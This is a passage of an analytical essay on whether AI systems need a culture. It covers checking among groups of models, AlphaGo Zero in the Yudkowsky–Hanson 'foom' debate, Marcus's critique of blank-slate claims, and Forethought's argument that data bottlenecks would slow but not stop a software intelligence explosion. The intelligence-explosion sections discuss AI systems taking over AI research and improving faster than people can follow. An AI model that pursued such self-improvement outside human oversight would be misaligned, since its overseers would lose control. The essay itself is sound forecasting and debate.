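Without checks on its solutions, the society ended up worse than its members had been at the start. It still produced, stored and learned from solutions, but many were presumably wrong.

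The value of unanimous checking depends on how different the models are. Suppose each of three judges accepts a wrong solution 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will accept it only 0.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure is still 20%. In Zhuang's experiment, a mixed group improved faster and reached a higher level than groups of similar models. But spreading knowledge by training every member on the same solutions tends to make them more alike, which can gradually weaken the group's checks.

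In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that language models lacked culture and self-play. Researchers had already tried self-play with small language models that year, in SPIRAL and Absolute Zero. His claim about culture is more accurate. POLIS has the basic parts of a culture, but its four members share solutions to a narrow set of problems, and nobody has shown such a group building on its own discoveries for hundreds of generations.

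### The argument from AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero seems to show that a machine can do without a culture altogether. The argument runs as follows:

1. In three days, AlphaGo Zero recovered knowledge of Go that people had taken centuries to build.
2. It needed no society to do this, since it had no teachers and no human games to study.
3. Other fields resemble Go closely enough for the same approach to work there.
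4. Advanced AI may therefore not need a society either, and could improve much faster than one.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the program as evidence in his long-running dispute with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, which the two men called "foom". Hanson expected slower and more widely shared progress, because he thought a capable system would need knowledge accumulated in many fields and specialised parts from many companies.

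AlphaGo Zero was trained without human knowledge of Go, yet it was stronger and simpler than its predecessors. A single laboratory built it. Yudkowsky pointed out that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far better than all of them, without any program redesigning itself. He presented this as evidence for his side of the debate, not as proof.

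The first premise is largely right, as the program's corner sequences show. But AlphaGo Zero still needed a great deal of experience, playing 4.9 million games in those three days. Someone who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 219,000, so the run was equivalent to about 22 such lifetimes. Silver and colleagues attribute human knowledge of Go to "millions of games played over thousands of years".

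Brinkmann and colleagues argue that this difference in speed explains why people depend on culture. Nobody can play millions of games, so players start from inherited solutions, which also limit what they think of trying. AlphaGo Zero could play enough games to start from random moves, so inherited solutions did not limit it.

The second premise depends on what counts as help from a society. Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge of Go that they had supplied:

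- The program had the complete rules, which it used in its search to work out legal moves, the positions they led to and the final score. Games also ended after 722 moves if the players had not both passed by then.
- It used Tromp–Taylor scoring in training, a precise method that can score a game even if the players stop before settling all the boundaries.
- Its input was a 19×19 image, and the network's structure matched the grid of the board.
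- It used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game, and neither does swapping the colours, apart from the points that White receives for moving second.

The list covers what someone would have to replace to apply the program to another game. It therefore leaves out the general design of the learner, which is the target of Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. The psychologist Gary Marcus describes an agent's abilities as

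$$\text{cognition}=f(a,r,k,e)$$

where $a$ stands for built-in algorithms, $r$ for built-in ways of representing things, $k$ for built-in knowledge and $e$ for experience. A true blank slate would have no $r$ or $k$ and only a minimal $a$, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. AlphaGo Zero had much more than that. Its programmers gave it tree search, which it did not have to learn, and convolutional layers, which let a network recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. Ten of its 17 authors had worked on the original AlphaGo, and one of them was Fan Hui, the European champion.

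Silver and colleagues tested how much the design mattered by training four networks on the same stored games. Replacing an older type of convolutional network with a residual network, a design borrowed from image recognition, added more than 600 Elo. Using one network for both moves and forecasts, instead of two separate ones, added about another 600. Yudkowsky can fairly cite this as evidence that a better design matters a great deal. But the design came from a research community that had built up its methods over decades, so the learner was still a product of human culture, even though it was given no human games.

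Marcus also suspected that DeepMind's earlier system for Atari games, which had less built in, would have failed at Go. He suspected too that DeepMind had tried it and not reported the result. He had no direct evidence for either suspicion. Later programs have weakened part of his case. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero no knowledge of chess, shogi or Go beyond the rules, and MuZero went further by learning to predict the consequences of moves. Both programs still used tree search.

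Marcus's prediction that different kinds of problem would need different methods has held up better. Ataraxos eventually mastered Stratego through self-play, but it needed a separate network to guess the hidden pieces and a special rule to damp its updates. Marcus also pointed out that a person who knows Go can play on a board of another size, or try to lose on purpose, without starting again. AlphaGo Zero's knowledge was tied to one board size and one objective, which makes it much less useful as a foundation for anything else.

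The argument depends most on its third premise, which Hanson disputed. He agreed that an economy based on AI might grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as wide as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more. In his experience, most real problems require complicated combinations of such tools, so finding another good one is little evidence that a few will ever be enough. Some readers answered that AlphaGo Zero had replaced a complicated combination with a single simple method, which is the kind of change that Hanson's view makes unlikely.

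Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate all the experience it needs. He replied that people had the same closed system and still took centuries to develop their knowledge of the game. A sceptic, he argued, would have to claim that the wider world contains vital facts that even a very fast learner could not learn quickly. That claim is more plausible than he made it sound. Faster thinking does not make a medical trial finish sooner, and an AI system can read about past trials only because people ran them and wrote down the results.

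Language models have since given each side some support. One general design now handles conversation, programming and research mathematics, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. Hanson had estimated that, at past rates of progress, AI with human breadth might be centuries away, and that now looks far too long. But these models got their breadth from an enormous body of human writing, the sort of accumulated knowledge that Hanson had stressed. AlphaGo Zero shows that a lineage can do without inherited human knowledge in a game, but nobody is known to have trained a model as general as these language models without it.

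### When the human literature runs out

A lineage that starts from human knowledge may reach a point where people have nothing more to teach it. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines what would happen then. It considers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve the software faster and faster, with little new hardware.

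One obstacle is what the author calls the human-quality ceiling, roughly the best training data that a developer can easily get from experts or their work, such as a recording of a skilled researcher designing an experiment. Until now, developers have improved their data mainly by filtering out bad material and paying for better examples. Above the ceiling, AI systems have to make the better examples themselves, for instance by thinking for a long time about a problem and training on the result. Reinforcement learning already produces some data of this quality, and setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. The author therefore expects progress above the ceiling to be slower but still possible. In many areas the data is already close to the ceiling, so if progress there has not slowed, the ceiling's effect is probably small.

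The other obstacle is a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer, the network design behind most of them, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs as well as the original paper. A design that an AI system has just invented has no such literature. A system could therefore match human researchers while using familiar methods, then fall behind them after inventing something better. Writing up the invention would only partly help, because current models need many varied examples to learn an idea well. AI systems could generate those examples too, but this would take time and computation.

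Forethought expects delay rather than a halt because working without human data slows every stage to about the same degree. If each stage would otherwise have been quicker than the last, it still will be. The author would be surprised if these obstacles made the whole process take more than twice as long.

The assumption of an equal handicap can be written as a formula. Let the first step take $t_0$ without any handicap, let each later step take a fraction $q$ of the time of the one before, and let $h_n$ be the factor by which missing human data lengthens step $n$. Then

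$$t_n=t_0\,q^{\,n}\,h_n$$

Progress keeps accelerating as long as $h_n$ grows by a factor of less than $1/q$ per step. The table gives an invented example, in months, with $q=1/2$.

| Step | No handicap | Every step takes 50% longer | Handicap starts at 50% and $h_n$ doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Second | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Third | 3 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 2.25 | 18 |
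| Total | 22.5 | 33.75 | 72 |

Forethought's conclusion can hold even if the handicap grows. In this example, the handicap could grow by half at every step and progress would still accelerate, though only slowly. If it doubled at every step, progress would no longer accelerate.

The problem might grow with each new paradigm, because less and less of the relevant text would come from people. The first new paradigm can be explained in terms of human textbooks, but the literature on the second would come from models that had learned the first from machine-written material, and so on. Any misunderstanding could pass from one stage to the next, along with the lineage's other blind spots. The models could also lose variety through model collapse, and Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that human involvement may be important for preventing this. Forethought itself acknowledges that purely synthetic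 data often works less well than a mixture containing some human data.

The best reply is that AI research provides its own checks, since a bad training technique lowers a model's scores no matter who wrote the textbook. The handicap could even shrink, because AI systems would be trying, among other things, to invent a way of learning from fewer examples. Once they could learn a new idea from as little material as a person needs, the handicap would largely disappear.

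The experiments on self-generated problems support both sides. R-Zero, which relied on its own majority votes, got worse after a few rounds, while the theorem prover with an exact checker was still ahead of ordinary training after 200. In much of AI research, the reliability of the available checks is somewhere between these two. An experiment can quickly show that a technique works, but not that a better one has been missed or that the research addresses the wrong question.

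Forethought also treats data separately from computation, and concedes that a shortage of computation could "very plausibly" block a software intelligence explosion. But data and computation are hard to separate, because long thinking, generated textbooks and new practice problems would replace human data by using more computation. A company with a fixed number of chips would have to take that computation from the experiments that produce new techniques.
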